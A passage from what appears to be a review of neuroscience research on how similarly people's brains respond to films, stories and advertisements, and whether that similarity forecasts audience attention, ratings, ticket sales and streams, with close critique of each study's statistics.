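These percentages are relative, so if unrelated people's responses correlated at 0.10, identical twins' would correlate at about 0.16. The average heritability, the share of the variation between people that is associated with their genetic relatedness, was only about 0.065. Much of the other 93.5 per cent is noise, so it can't all be attributed to upbringing. Heritability was more than 1.5 times as high in the slowest fluctuations, which rise and fall over roughly one to four minutes, and this increase was larger in regions that combine information than in sensory ones.

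When Gruskin and colleagues also applied hyperalignment, heritability fell by 25 to 33 per cent, depending on the scanning day and the version of the method. A quarter to a third of the genetic effect was therefore due to relatives' brains having similar layouts, and the rest to other similarities in how they respond.

### Background knowledge and interpretation

Besides fixed traits such as genes and cortical layout, a sentence of background information can change how a person's brain responds to a story. In *Same Story, Different Story*, Yeshurun, Swanson and colleagues (2017) scanned two groups of people listening to the same J. D. Salinger story, in which a man telephones a friend late at night because his wife hasn't come home. One group had learned beforehand that the wife was having an affair with the friend, and the other that the husband was paranoid. In higher-order brain regions,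 including the default mode network, responses were more alike within each group than between the groups. Because the researchers decided which background each group received, they could show that the information caused the difference, which comparisons between existing groups cannot do.

Viewers' brain responses to the same film can depend on what they know about the story. *Neural representations of naturalistic events are updated* used a film in which a doctor turns out at the end to be a ghost. Some viewers knew the twist in advance and others did not, but the images and sounds were identical for everyone. Within parts of the default mode network, brain patterns were more similar between two groups who both believed the doctor was alive than between one of those groups and the viewers who knew he was a ghost.

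Shared background can also make viewers' brain responses more similar. In *The Importance of Semantic Network Brain Regions in Integrating Prior Knowledge*, people watched dialogues with or without knowing how the conversation had begun. Those who knew the beginning had higher ISC in several regions involved in meaning, including the left angular gyrus. In an online version, participants who knew the beginning also described the clips in more similar words. A video may therefore be able to reduce some differences between viewers by supplying context that part of its audience lacks. However, *Context modulates brain state dynamics and behavioral responses during narrative comprehension* describes the differences due to background as "modest in magnitude", and both groups in that study went through many of the same brain states.

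Interpretations vary even among viewers with the same background. To study this variation, researchers use inter-subject representational similarity analysis. They score every pair of viewers on how similar their brain responses were and on how similar their interpretations (or moods, or personalities) are, then test whether the two sets of scores correlate. Sixteen viewers make 120 pairs, but each viewer appears in 15 of them, so the pairs are not independent and the statistics have to allow for that.

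In *Shared understanding of narratives is correlated with shared neural responses*, Nguyen, Vanderwal and Hasson applied the method to a seven-minute animation in which geometric shapes act out a story. People who understood the story similarly had similar brain responses. For *Inferior parietal lobule and early visual areas support elicitation of individualized meanings*, 16 women listed the words that had come to mind during an eight-minute story. Those with similar lists had similar responses in the supramarginal and angular gyri.

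Not every trait has been linked to how similarly viewers' brains respond. In *Exploring Neural Idiosyncrasies in Response to Autonomous Sensory Meridian Response Videos* (2025), Lee, Youk and colleagues scanned 72 young South Koreans watching popular videos of whispering and scratching sounds, which many people use to relax. The similarity between two viewers' stress levels did not predict how similarly they responded in 16 brain regions related to stress. Viewers' responses to the videos did correlate in some of these regions, but no more than during a video of someone eating.

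### Political attitudes

Leong, Chen and colleagues, in *Conservative and liberal attitudes drive polarized neural responses to political content*, scanned conservatives and liberals as they watched videos about immigration policy. According to TheScienceBreaker's *Brain activity of conservatives and liberals diverge while watching the news*, a summary for general readers, the groups' brain activity diverged in only one region, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which helps interpret stories. After the videos, liberals' attitudes had moved towards the liberal position on the policy, and conservatives' attitudes had moved away from it.

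If the two camps saw and heard the videos in the same way, then a single video can hold the attention of both while polarising them. But there may have been differences elsewhere in the brain that went undetected, and other research disagrees about where the difference lies. *Polarized neural responses to political narratives are sensitive to small variations in self-reported political perspectives* found differences between groups in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. For anti-immigration stories it also found differences in a touch region and in the temporal lobe, though its index of polarisation differed significantly only in the prefrontal area. It cites earlier work by Katabi and colleagues in which people who shared strong political opinions also had synchronised sensory responses. The pattern changed with the content of the story, so one set of immigration videos can't establish how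 partisans respond to politics in general.

### Friends and strangers

In *Similar neural responses predict friendship* (2018), Parkinson, Kleinbaum and Wheatley asked all 279 students in a graduate programme who their friends were, and scanned 42 of them while they watched clips of comedy, documentaries and debates. Friends' brain responses were more alike than those of people further apart in the social network. A one standard deviation increase in the similarity of two students' responses was associated with a 47 per cent increase in the likelihood that they were friends, after controlling for age, gender, nationality, ethnicity and handedness.

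The 47 per cent figure comes from a logistic regression, so it refers to the odds. In the whole cohort, about 4.5 per cent of pairs were mutual friends. At that base rate, a 47 per cent increase in the odds raises the chance to about 6.5 per cent. In a related analysis of how many steps apart two students were in the network, differences in nationality and gender were stronger predictors than neural similarity.

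Friends might respond alike because they have influenced each other, so Shen, Hyon and colleagues (2025), in *Neural similarity predicts whether strangers become friends*, scanned 41 students before their course began, most within days of their arrival on campus. Similarity did not differ significantly between future friends and all other pairs. Future friends did respond more alike than pairs who ended up three steps apart in the social network, but only in part of the left orbitofrontal cortex, and demographic similarity seemed to account for this difference.

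A clearer difference appeared between pairs who grew closer over the following six months and pairs who drifted apart. Those who grew closer had responded more alike as strangers in 40 cortical regions, the thalamus and the left amygdala. Again, they did not differ significantly from pairs whose distance stayed the same. The evidence suggests that similar responses precede friendship, but it depends on which pairs one compares.

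The students also rated how enjoyable and interesting they found each clip, but similar ratings did not explain the link between brain responses and later closeness. Two people can apparently enjoy a clip equally while their brains respond to it differently.

### Lonely viewers, autistic viewers and older viewers

In the studies of background knowledge and politics, each group had its own typical response, so a producer could in principle make one version for each group. Lonely people may be harder to cater for, because they may not share a typical response. Baek, Hyon and colleagues (2023), in *Lonely Individuals Process the World in Idiosyncratic Ways*, showed 14 videos to 66 first-year university students and divided the students at the median score on a loneliness questionnaire. Pairs of lonely students had lower ISC than pairs of non-lonely students in parts of the default mode network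 and several other regions. Lonely students' responses were no more similar to one another than to those of the other students.

The result held after the researchers allowed for how many friends the students had, so a lack of friends alone doesn't explain it. The study doesn't show whether idiosyncratic responses cause loneliness or result from it. Jeong and Kim (2026) studied a larger sample of 178 people in *Loneliness as a modulator of intersubject neural alignment*. During social scenes, lonely people again responded more idiosyncratically in the default mode network, but they responded more alike in the nucleus accumbens, where Baek and colleagues had found the opposite.

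In *Shared and Idiosyncratic Cortical Activation Patterns in Autism*, Hasson, Avidan and colleagues compared the brain responses of nine autistic men and eight typical viewers during ten minutes of *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. Responses correlated somewhat from one autistic viewer to another in early visual and auditory areas but varied widely elsewhere. Four people from each group watched the excerpt twice, and each autistic viewer's responses were reliably similar across the two viewings. Without the second viewing, the low ISC could have been mistaken for noise or inattention. After the researchers filtered out each autistic viewer's idiosyncratic response, the remaining response resembled that of typical viewers.

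Everyone in both groups answered the questions about the excerpt correctly, so low ISC, even in regions that help people follow a story, doesn't necessarily mean that a viewer didn't understand it. But the groups were tiny, particularly for the repeat viewing, and the questions were easy ones, such as where the film takes place.

Older viewers also respond less alike. Campbell, Shafto and colleagues (2015), in *Idiosyncratic responding during movie-watching predicted by age differences in attentional control*, scanned 218 adults from a population cohort during a film. ISC declined with age, and the decline was associated with poorer scores on tests of attentional control. Age differences in ISC may therefore partly reflect differences in attention rather than in how people understand or value the film. Most of the other studies here scanned students or adults under 40, so they probably overstate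 how similarly a general audience would respond.

There is even less evidence about culture. The Australians and Americans who watched *Partly Cloudy* responded alike, but both groups live in English-speaking countries where Pixar films are familiar. Nearly 88 per cent of the participants in the twin study described themselves as white. The South Korean study had no comparison group from another country. To show that viewers all over the world share a response, researchers would need to show the same video, preferably one that doesn't depend on language, to people in many countries, and to show it twice to some of them.

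### Shared and private taste

Repetition is also useful with ratings, which measure what people find appealing more directly than brain responses do. If people rate the same items twice, disagreements between them that recur reflect private taste, and those that don't are noise. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More: Is Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder?*, separated private taste from noise in ratings of facial attractiveness, and found that private taste influenced the ratings about as much as shared taste did.

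Hönekopp argues that the many psychologists who believed people largely agree about faces had misread Cronbach's alpha, which in this setting measures the reliability of the average rating. If every pair among 30 raters correlates at only 0.3, the average is still very reliable, with an alpha of 0.93, but a single rater's scores correlate with the average of the others at only about 0.53. A group's average brain response can likewise be reliable even when individual viewers differ considerably.

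Agreement also depends on what people are judging. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues found in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture* (2018) that people agreed more about faces and landscapes than about buildings and works of art. Films seem closer to art in this respect. Wallisch and Whritner found in *Strikingly Low Agreement in the Appraisal of Motion Pictures* (2017) that two people's ratings of the same well-known films typically correlate only weakly. Some of that disagreement may be noise, because a single rating, perhaps given years after seeing the film, is not very reliable. People also tend to choose films they expect to like, which narrows the range of ratings and lowers the correlation.

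### How much is common at each level

The share of the response that viewers have in common seems to shrink from sensation to personal taste, but these studies measured different things in different people, so their figures can't be compared directly.

- **Sensation:** In visual and auditory cortex, most of the repeatable response to a film is common to the group. Hyperalignment raises ISC there further.
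- **Comprehension:** People with the same background information follow a story in broadly similar ways, and a sentence of different background can split them. The personal part exceeds the shared part in much of the cortex beyond the sensory areas, but an unknown fraction of it is only a difference in layout.
- **Evaluation:** The personal part is most prominent in prefrontal cortex, which is also where conservatives and liberals diverged. Prefrontal regions do more than evaluate, so this is weaker evidence about evaluation than it may appear.
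- **Taste:** About half of the repeatable variation in ratings of faces is shared. The share is lower for art, and probably for films.

A video could attract nearly everyone without pleasing them all equally, since two people may keep watching for different reasons. If so, differences in taste would not strictly limit how many people a video can attract, though they would make it harder for a producer to assume that a feature that delights one viewer will delight another.

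## Attention experiments: whether a shared response means captured attention

Viewers' brains may respond alike to a video because the images and sounds drive everyone's senses in the same way, because everyone is paying attention, or because everyone understands the story alike. Comparing different videos can't separate these causes, since a Hitchcock episode and a fixed shot of a park differ in all three respects. A better test is to show the same video and change what viewers do while it plays.

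### The same video, with and without attention

EEG researchers ran this test with six-minute clips from *Bang! You're Dead* and *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. Twenty people watched each clip normally, then watched it again while silently counting backwards from 1,000 in sevens, which makes it almost impossible to follow a story. Another 20 people did the same with three sound recordings: a story told live on stage, the same story with its words shuffled, and a Japanese comedian none of them could understand. ISC was lower during counting for all five items, and for some it fell by more than half.

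The researchers then tried to tell whether a person had been paying attention by correlating that person's EEG with recordings from attentive viewers. They scored this method by the probability that a random attentive recording would match the attentive group better than a random recording made during counting, so chance would give 0.5. The score was 1.0 for the Hitchcock clip, 0.88 for the western and 0.76 for the intact story, but no better than chance for the shuffled words or the Japanese. Using the strength of alpha waves instead gave scores below 0.56 for every item. These waves have a rhythm of about ten cycles a second and usually grow stronger when attention turns inward.

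A score of 1.0 is impressive, but it was for detecting people who were counting in sevens, which viewers rarely do while watching television. A viewer who is half watching and half reading messages would be harder to detect. The score also compares people who watched the same clip. ISC was much higher for the films than for the sound recordings, so a higher ISC for one item than for another doesn't show that people paid it more attention.

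The sound recordings also showed which EEG components depend on attention. Counting lowered ISC in the first component across the three recordings combined. In the second component, it lowered ISC most for the intact story, less for the version with shuffled words and not detectably for the Japanese recording. ISC in the third component was close to chance throughout. The researchers did not conclude from this pattern that the second component is a marker of understanding, because overall ISC was about as high for the shuffled version as for the intact story.

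Attentive viewers tend to look at the same things, so their brains may respond alike simply because their eyes receive the same images. To check, the researchers asked 17 more people to keep their gaze inside a small square at the centre of the screen. During the Hitchcock clip, their gaze was on average 14.7 pixels from the group's mean position, compared with 44.5 for people who looked around freely. If shared images explained the effect, ISC should have risen when people held their gaze still. It rose slightly during counting but dropped considerably during normal attention, perhaps because holding one's eyes still is itself a distraction. Even with their gaze held still, viewers had lower ISC when counting than when attending normally.

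Another 20 people counted first and attended second, to rule out an effect of repetition. ISC during counting was about the same in either order. But ISC during attentive viewing was much lower in people who had counted first, even though they had supposedly ignored the clip while counting.

Repetition has a similar effect in fMRI. In *Structured Neural Variability from Repeated Naturalistic Video Watching Experiences*, 20 people watched 24 short videos in five separate sessions, and intersubject correlation (ISC) fell progressively in all brain regions. This is a problem for using ISC to measure attention capture, because capture includes repeat views. A video that people choose to watch five times could show falling ISC while it still holds their attention. However, the researchers imposed the repeats in these experiments, so some of the fall may reflect boredom.

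In *EEG in the classroom*, 12 people watched videos individually on a tablet computer, and another 12 watched them with the scenes shuffled. Films with a strong, coherent narrative produced higher ISC, which the paper attributes to attention amplifying the brain's early responses to images. If that is right, ISC in EEG behaves roughly like the strength of the sensory stimulation multiplied by attention, so an absorbing video with gentle images could score the same as a dull one full of flashes.

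### Attention without a common story

fMRI can show whether a shared response extends beyond the sensory regions. *Successful Public Speaking Enhances Neural Alignment in Audience Language Networks* compared responses to more and less successful speeches. ISC was relatively high in visual cortex for both kinds, but only the more successful speeches also produced high ISC in several higher regions, including parts of the frontal and temporal lobes. The paper takes the agreement in sensory regions as confirmation that participants stayed attentive throughout. That is a weak check, given that visual cortex responds just as reliably to a film shuffled into nonsense.

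The short clips in a social media feed have no common story. In *Learning via short videos impairs memory accuracy and reduces brain synchrony*, Wei, Dong and colleagues tested how this affects viewers. Petrova (2026) summarises the study for general readers in *Neuroscientists shed light on the illusion of learning from short videos*. One group watched a continuous ten-minute segment of a travel documentary. The other watched five to seven short clips of related footage, separated by filler such as silent drone shots of landscapes. Both versions contained the same number of spoken words and the same amount of factual information.

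In two experiments with 180 and 185 students, those who watched the clips did worse on an immediate quiz than those who watched the continuous video, whether or not they knew a quiz was coming. The researchers then scanned 59 other people. During the continuous video, viewers' responses aligned in the superior parietal lobule, which helps direct attention, and in the precuneus, which is involved in memory for events. During the clips, responses aligned mainly in regions for hearing and basic attention, and ISC was higher than during the continuous video in areas such as the middle frontal gyrus, which reacts to sudden changes.

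Petrova describes the viewers of the clips as highly alert but too busy reorienting to absorb the facts. This is plausible, but the middle frontal gyrus has many functions, so higher ISC there is weak evidence of alertness. The clips also came slowly compared with a feed, at five to seven in ten minutes, filler included, or about one every minute and a half to two minutes.

The experiment implies that people watching a feed can keep responding alike to sights and sounds without building up a shared account of what they have seen. It doesn't show that such material keeps people watching, because participants in the scanner couldn't swipe and the experiment measured memory rather than viewing time. A real feed also gives each user a different sequence of clips, so researchers can calculate ISC for a single clip that many users see but not for an evening's scrolling. If feeds hold attention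 for hours, they must recapture it with each clip, evidently without needing a coherent story across clips.

Memory is itself an imperfect sign of attention. In *Attentional state, not trait, predicts test performance in video-based learning*, EEG ISC during short educational videos was the strongest predictor of scores on an immediate test, although working memory and academic grades also contributed. By contrast, *Enhanced word learning and neural synchrony during children's storytelling* found that 24 children responded alike to videos, but their ISC was not significantly related to how much they learned. With a sample that small, only a correlation above about 0.40 would be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

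### A live audience

Most people in these experiments watched alone. Rai, Lee and colleagues (2025) recorded EEG from 59 spectators, up to 23 at a time, at three live performances of a contemporary dance piece, reported in *Delta-band audience brain synchrony tracks engagement with live and recorded dance*. They applied correlated components analysis to five-second windows and found that synchrony was strongest in the delta band (1–4 Hz). Synchrony peaked in a slow section in which both dancers looked and smiled at individual spectators. About half of the live audience later named this section among the most memorable moments.

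Other people watched a video of the third performance alone in a laboratory. Their synchrony rose and fell at similar points to the live audience's, but averaged 0.02 rather than 0.03. The live audiences also reported greater absorption and attention than people who saw a recording in the laboratory, a dance studio or a cinema. Watching with others may matter more than the dancers' physical presence, because cinema viewers did not differ from the live audiences on a related measure of how closely their delta waves lined up. But the cinema showed a professionally edited video and the laboratory showed an unedited one, so the editing could also have made a difference.

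The evidence linking synchrony to engagement is weaker than the evidence comparing settings. Rai and colleagues asked 23 online viewers to rate the third performance moment by moment. The median rating was higher in sections where the live audience's synchrony exceeded a resting baseline (0.52 against 0.43), but the mean reported in the article was lower in those sections (0.46 against 0.51). In the first performance, synchrony was lower in every section than during the audience's rest before the show, yet this audience reported being as engaged as the other two.

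### Where people look

Eye tracking is cheaper than brain recording and measures one part of attention more directly. In *Collective Behaviour in Video Viewing*, Burleson-Lesser, Morone and colleagues (2017) tracked the eyes of 25 people as they each watched 65 advertisements from the 2014 Super Bowl. Advertisements that drew more similar eye movements tended to get higher public ratings (correlation 0.45).

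To test whether all the viewers' eyes moved together, the researchers used a model from the physics of magnets and flocks of birds. They assigned each pair of viewers a link strength, which measured how closely the directions of their eye movements matched after accounting for what both had in common with other viewers. They then scaled all the link strengths up or down together. Eye movements in the model range from random when the links are very weak to synchronized when they are very strong, and the correlation between viewers is greatest at a critical point in between.

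The most popular advertisements lay close to that point, where viewers tended to form distinct groups. During a Doritos advertisement called "Cowboy Kid", several groups looked in different directions at once, yet the overall similarity of eye movements was among the highest in the set. An advertisement can therefore appeal to a large audience even when viewers don't all look at the same place.

Everyone watched alone, so the "interactions" in the model only describe similarity. The physics model adds little to predictions of popularity. Advertisements closer to the critical point had higher public ratings, with a correlation of 0.41, but the similarity of eye movements alone predicted ratings slightly better. The evidence for groups is tentative because it comes from the 48 advertisements nearest the critical point, and the researchers suspect that their measure of grouping may be unreliable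 for the rest.

Public ratings measure liking, not whether people watch to the end. Ye and Wedel (2026), in *ViASNet*, review more direct evidence. In 2010, Teixeira and colleagues found that viewers were more likely to skip or zap a television advertisement when viewers differed more in where they looked. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the advertisement had failed to engage people or guide their attention.

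The reverse inference, from concentrated gaze to interest, is less safe. According to Ye and Wedel, coherent narratives align people's gaze because viewers anticipate what will happen next, but people also tend to look at the centre of the screen after every cut. So an editor could probably raise gaze agreement just by cutting more often. Brasel and Gips found an even clearer counterexample in people trying to skip advertisements, who fixate on a small central area of the screen while fast-forwarding.

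### When viewers can leave

Volunteers in a laboratory can seldom skip a video, so Cohen and colleagues recorded EEG from 20 people and got data on stopping early from others who had watched the same videos online. The ten videos were animated true stories, on average 161 seconds long. StoryCorps, which produced five of them, supplied records of about 2.5 million viewers. The researchers also gave 1,000 paid participants 15 minutes to watch as much or as little of the ten videos as they liked. Watching all ten in full would have taken 27 minutes.

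They measured engagement, E, as the inverse of the rate at which viewers leave, and modelled it as

log E(t) = log E₀ + β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + β₃x₃(t),

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the ISC of the three strongest EEG components in each 12-second stretch of video, the β values are fitted weights and E₀ is a constant baseline. The baseline came out at 212 seconds and average engagement at 307 seconds. Most of the difference came from the second component, which multiplied the baseline by about 1.5.

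Cohen and colleagues fitted the model to the paid participants and tested it on the public, whose engagement correlated with the model's predictions at 0.56 across 78 stretches of video. Part of this correlation arises regardless of content, because viewers of any video tend to leave near the beginning or the end. When the researchers paired brain data from one video with data on when viewers left another, the correlation was still 0.28 on average. The model thus explained about 31 per cent of the variance in engagement between stretches when the videos matched, and about 8 per cent when they didn't.

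Another group of paid participants watched part of each video, estimated how long a 12-second interval had lasted, and could then finish the video or move on. The share who finished correlated with the EEG prediction at 0.31, or about 10 per cent of the variance. Neither the brain data nor the leaving data predicted how long people thought the interval lasted on average. However, people's estimates varied less when ISC was higher, with correlations of −0.27 in one group and −0.23 in another. These correlations are weak, but they suggest that a shared response extends to people's sense of time.

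This is some of the best evidence that ISC is related to whether viewers keep watching, but it covers only one genre, and five videos are too few to show whether videos with higher ISC keep more of their audience. The two groups of viewers also become less comparable as a video goes on, because after two minutes the online audience consists of people who wanted to stay, while the EEG group still includes anyone who would have left after ten seconds.

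Sustained attention has the strongest evidence of the three possible causes of a shared response as a predictor of whether people keep watching. The second component, which contributed most to the prediction, also best separated attending from counting. Sensory drive may still play a part, since Cohen and colleagues note that this component appears for narratives with sound but not for those with only images, and may reflect auditory processing. Common understanding has not had a comparable test. Nguyen and colleagues linked it to similar responses in the default mode network, but their participants were not choosing whether to keep watching. In a feed, people may also swipe away within a second or two, long before the first 12-second stretch ends.

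## Audience forecasts from how alike a few viewers' brains respond

Cohen and colleagues used ISC to model when viewers would leave a video, but broadcasters and advertisers often have to choose from several finished items the one that a large audience will like or watch most. Neuroforecasting uses brain activity from a small group to forecast the behaviour of a separate, larger group. Earlier attempts used the strength of activity, for example in reward regions such as the nucleus accumbens. In *Audience preferences are predicted by temporal reliability of neural processing*, Dmochowski, Bezdek and colleagues (2014) instead used how alike viewers' brain responses were.

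### One episode of a television series

Researchers recorded EEG from 16 people aged 19 to 32 as they watched the first episode of the zombie drama *The Walking Dead*, including the advertisements from its original broadcast in 2010. The public had already reacted before the recordings were made, so "forecast" here means predicting one group's behaviour from another group's brain responses, not predicting the future.

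The researchers first measured the public's reaction through tweets. Of 19,000 tweets about the show during the broadcast, 1,947 referred to something in the episode, and three assistants who did not know the hypothesis matched these to its 190 scenes. The researchers then predicted the logarithm of each scene's tweet rate from a weighted sum of the ISC of the three strongest EEG components. The predictions correlated with the actual values at 0.40, and so explained 16 per cent of the variance.

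The second measure was the size of the television audience in each minute. Because viewers may decide whether to change channel based on the last few minutes, the researchers used ISC over the previous three minutes. It correlated with audience size at 0.60, accounting for 36 per cent of the variance. Sudden drops in audience during advertisements could have produced this result, but the correlation was still 0.58 with the advertisements excluded.

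In both analyses, the researchers chose the weights to fit the same data they then predicted. This hardly matters for the tweets, because three meaningless predictors would explain only about 1.6 per cent of the variance across 190 independent scenes. It could matter more for the audience figures, because successive three-minute windows share two minutes of EEG and an audience changes little from one minute to the next. The 86 minutes therefore contain far fewer than 86 independent observations.

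Both results also come from within a single episode, so they suggest which parts of it drew a reaction, but not whether another series would have drawn more viewers. A reaction does not imply approval either, since some of the tweets were negative.

### Twenty Super Bowl advertisements

To compare different items, Dmochowski and colleagues showed 12 people ten advertisements from the 2012 Super Bowl, which an online panel of more than 7,000 people had rated. The correlation between ISC and the panel's average ratings was 0.90. The same 12 people then watched ten advertisements from 2013, and the correlation was 0.73. For all 20 advertisements together it was 0.81, so ISC explained 66 per cent of the variance in ratings. Because there were so few advertisements, the researchers added up the three ISC values instead of fitting weights to the ratings, which avoids the problem with the television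 episode.

Press reports treated a correlation of 0.40 as predicting 40 per cent of the Twitter traffic and one of 0.90 as 90 per cent accuracy. Those correlations explain 16 and 81 per cent of the variance, and neither percentage is a rate of correct predictions.

ISC predicted the public's ratings better than it predicted those of the 12 people whose brain responses it was calculated from. Its correlation with their average ratings was 0.51, explaining 26 per cent of the variance. Averages over 12 people are noisier than averages over thousands, but simulations suggested that this noise would lower the correlation only to about 0.75. The researchers conjecture that individual preferences depend on slower reasoning and feelings that leave no reliable trace in the EEG, and that these preferences cancel out in a large audience. Even among the 12, the highest and lowest ratings of the same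 advertisement were on average more than six points apart on a ten-point scale.

The result is based on very few advertisements. The 95 per cent interval for the 2013 correlation ran from −0.06 to 0.95, and a single advertisement accounted for the drop from the year before. The second year is a useful check because it used new material, but the viewers were the same.

The 12 viewers' own ratings, which were cheaper to collect than EEG, correlated with the public's at 0.77. They explained 59 per cent of the variance in the public's ratings, against 66 per cent for EEG. The two measures overlapped only partly, and a calculation from the three published correlations shows that a regression using both would explain about 83 per cent. EEG may therefore add a good deal to a questionnaire, although a two-variable model fitted to 20 advertisements will fit those advertisements better than it would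 predict new ones.

In an fMRI version of the test, with 14 other people and the same 20 advertisements, ISC correlated with the public's ratings at only 0.34, which was not significant. This is weak evidence against the EEG result, because a 30-second advertisement is too short for a stable ISC in fMRI, and a correlation across 20 advertisements has to reach about 0.44 to be significant.

Even a reliable forecast would not show whether high ISC causes high ratings. Dmochowski and colleagues point out that better production might raise both. In that case, a producer could raise ISC with a simple technique, such as more frequent cuts, without raising ratings. They add that researchers who identified the features that make viewers respond alike could use them to forecast audiences without brain recordings.

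### Trailers before the film comes out

In *A Ticket for Your Thoughts*, Barnett and Cerf recorded EEG from 58 people who had come to a commercial cinema near Chicago to see a film of their choice, and analysed their responses to 13 trailers. They tracked how the strength of each person's alpha waves rose and fell, correlated this between every pair of people who had seen the same trailer, and averaged the result over 32 electrodes. Dmochowski and colleagues, by contrast, calculated ISC by correlating the EEG voltages themselves.

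Films whose trailers produced more similar brain responses across viewers later had higher weekly ticket sales, with a correlation of 0.68. More people also remembered those trailers in a surprise survey after the film (0.66). Heart rate, breathing and skin conductance did not significantly predict sales, which makes simple arousal a less likely explanation.

With 13 trailers, the standard formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.90 for the main correlation. The result also depends on the measure of sales. For the main correlation, Barnett and Cerf divided each film's revenue by its weeks in release. The correlation was 0.51 for opening-weekend revenue and 0.52 for total revenue, and neither was significant.

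Similarity did better than the audience's own ratings (0.43) or the price they said they would pay for a ticket (0.02). But the comparison favored similarity, because it used data from everyone who had watched a trailer, while people rated only the trailers they remembered. On average, about a third of them remembered any given trailer. The number of people who remembered a trailer, which can be counted without EEG, correlated with sales at 0.56.

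Trailers with fewer spoken words produced more similar responses among viewers (a correlation of −0.68), as did trailers with visually simpler images (−0.71). Barnett and Cerf take this as a reason to keep messages simple. Given these correlations, a word count might have forecast sales about as well as the EEG did.

### Songs from two albums

In Leeuwis, Pistone and colleagues (2021), *A Sound Prediction*, 30 people listened to 24-second fragments of 24 songs within days of their release. The songs came from an R&B album by Kehlani and a pop album by Charli XCX. Like Barnett and Cerf, the researchers used alpha waves, but they kept only three central electrodes, partly because such electrodes had worked best for the trailers. They then compared synchrony with the songs' Spotify streams three weeks and ten months later.

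After the researchers removed the biggest hit from each regression, synchrony explained about 40 per cent of the variance at three weeks and 39 per cent at ten months. With the hits included, it explained 28 and 24 per cent. Removing an extreme value is common statistical practice, but a record company mainly wants to identify the hits.

Synchrony's advantage over listeners' ratings is also less clear than it seems. Leeuwis and colleagues used Kendall's τ, a correlation based on rank order, and set a strict significance threshold because they ran eight tests. For streams at ten months, the correlation with synchrony was just significant (τ = 0.41) and the correlation with ratings was not (τ = 0.36), but the difference between them is tiny. Adding synchrony to a regression that already contained the ratings and whether the song had been a single raised the variance explained from 33 to 62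 per cent, which is better evidence that synchrony adds information.

Much of the relationship may reflect the difference between the albums. The R&B album had far more streams and, in one of the article's analyses, higher synchrony, although another passage says that synchrony did not differ. Within the R&B album, synchrony still forecast streams at three weeks, but it did not forecast streams at ten months within either album. A label choosing singles from one album would need synchrony to forecast streams among that album's songs.

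Leeuwis and colleagues also used an odd measure of synchrony. They took the absolute value of each correlation, so two listeners whose alpha waves moved in opposite directions counted as synchronised, and even unrelated signals would score well above zero. The whole forecast depends on small differences between songs, whose scores averaged 29.9 on a scale that runs to 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.6.

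### Commercials watched again and again

Repetition makes a weak EEG signal easier to measure, and people see the same commercial many times. Hoshi, Hirayama and colleagues (2023), in *Spatiotemporal consistency of neural responses to repeatedly presented video stimuli*, showed 23 people ten Japanese commercials ten times each. They measured consistency within each viewer (intra-subject correlation) rather than between viewers (ISC). They took the public's preferences from a monthly survey in which 3,000 consumers name their favourite commercials from memory.

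The researchers' index correlated with public preference at 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the viewers' own ratings. To build it, they extracted three scalp patterns from the consistent activity in viewers' responses, then scored each commercial by how closely its patterns resembled those of the most popular commercial in the set, so the index does not measure consistency alone. Only the second of the three patterns predicted preference.

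Computing the forecast therefore requires already knowing the winner. The researchers also include the winner among the ten data points and compare it with itself, so part of the correlation is built in. They repeated the experiment with 16 new people and eight new commercials and pooled the results, but removed one commercial as an outlier. An advantage over the Super Bowl experiment is that some commercials had not yet aired when the researchers made the recordings, but there were only two of these.

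In *Machines learn neuromarketing*, Hakim, Klorfeld and colleagues (2021) tested their predictions more carefully than most. They recorded EEG from 31 people who watched six food commercials three times each, and trained several machine-learning models on 15 EEG measures, five of which were forms of ISC. The models predicted each commercial's rank, from first to sixth, on two public measures, its performance on YouTube and the opinions of 172 people online. The baseline was a standard marketing questionnaire that the 31 viewers also answered.

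For both public measures, the questionnaire alone predicted better than EEG alone, and the two together predicted best. On YouTube ranks, adding EEG to the questionnaire reduced the typical error (the root mean square error) from 2.04 places to 1.78, which Hakim and colleagues present as a 12.7 per cent improvement. But guessing "third" for all six commercials would also give an error of 1.78, because the guesses would be wrong by two places, one, none, one, two and three (√(19/6)). The models did beat versions trained on shuffled ranks, which had an error of about 2.4, so they had probably learned something, but their forecasts are too inaccurate to guide advertising spending.

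The models were also trained on information that a marketer would lack. For each viewer, the researchers held back all the recordings of one randomly chosen commercial and tested the model on those, but the training data still included other viewers' responses to the same commercial, labelled with the same public rank. A model could learn to recognise a commercial from brain responses to its brightness or rhythm and assign it the right rank, without learning anything about its appeal. Hakim and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that it is worst when there are few commercials. A stricter test would hold back every viewer's recordings of a commercial.

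### Film clips and business pitches

In *Cortical Response Similarities Predict which Audiovisual Clips Individuals Viewed*, Bridwell, Roth and colleagues (2015) recorded EEG from 17 people during 16 four-minute clips from films, television series and comedy acts. Viewers' responses were similar enough to one another to identify which clip a person was watching 33 per cent of the time, against 6 per cent by chance. But people with similar clip preferences did not have detectably more similar responses.

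Bridwell and colleagues compared people, but forecasting requires comparing items. A clip that aligns everyone's responses could be popular overall even if two fans of it respond no more alike than a fan and a critic. Their result fits the finding that ISC tracked the public's ratings of Super Bowl advertisements better than the viewers' own. It counts against using EEG similarity to sort viewers by taste, so it is more relevant to tailoring than to forecasts for a whole audience.

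*Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data* (Yun, Heaton and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test of forecasting. In the study, 28 people with a background in business watched 14 pitches from *Shark Tank*, an American television programme in which entrepreneurs ask a panel of investors for money. The researchers measured how similar the viewers' alpha waves were at three central electrodes, again following Barnett and Cerf.

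ISC averaged over a whole pitch had a correlation of only 0.13 with the money raised. The viewers' own guesses about which companies would get a deal had a higher correlation, 0.46, but neither was significant. ISC also did not predict, at any point in the pitch, how interested 497 people online were in investing. The online result is more relevant to mass audiences, because one or two investors often decide the outcome on the programme.

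ISC did correlate with whether a pitch got a deal, at about 0.6, but only around 47 to 50 seconds in. Yun and colleagues suggest this is when entrepreneurs reveal their product. But they tested 59 overlapping five-second windows, and about three would pass the usual significance test by chance. Since neighbouring windows share four of their five seconds, chance results tend to appear in several windows in a row, much as these correlations do. For the trailers, the best window was 16 to 21 seconds in.

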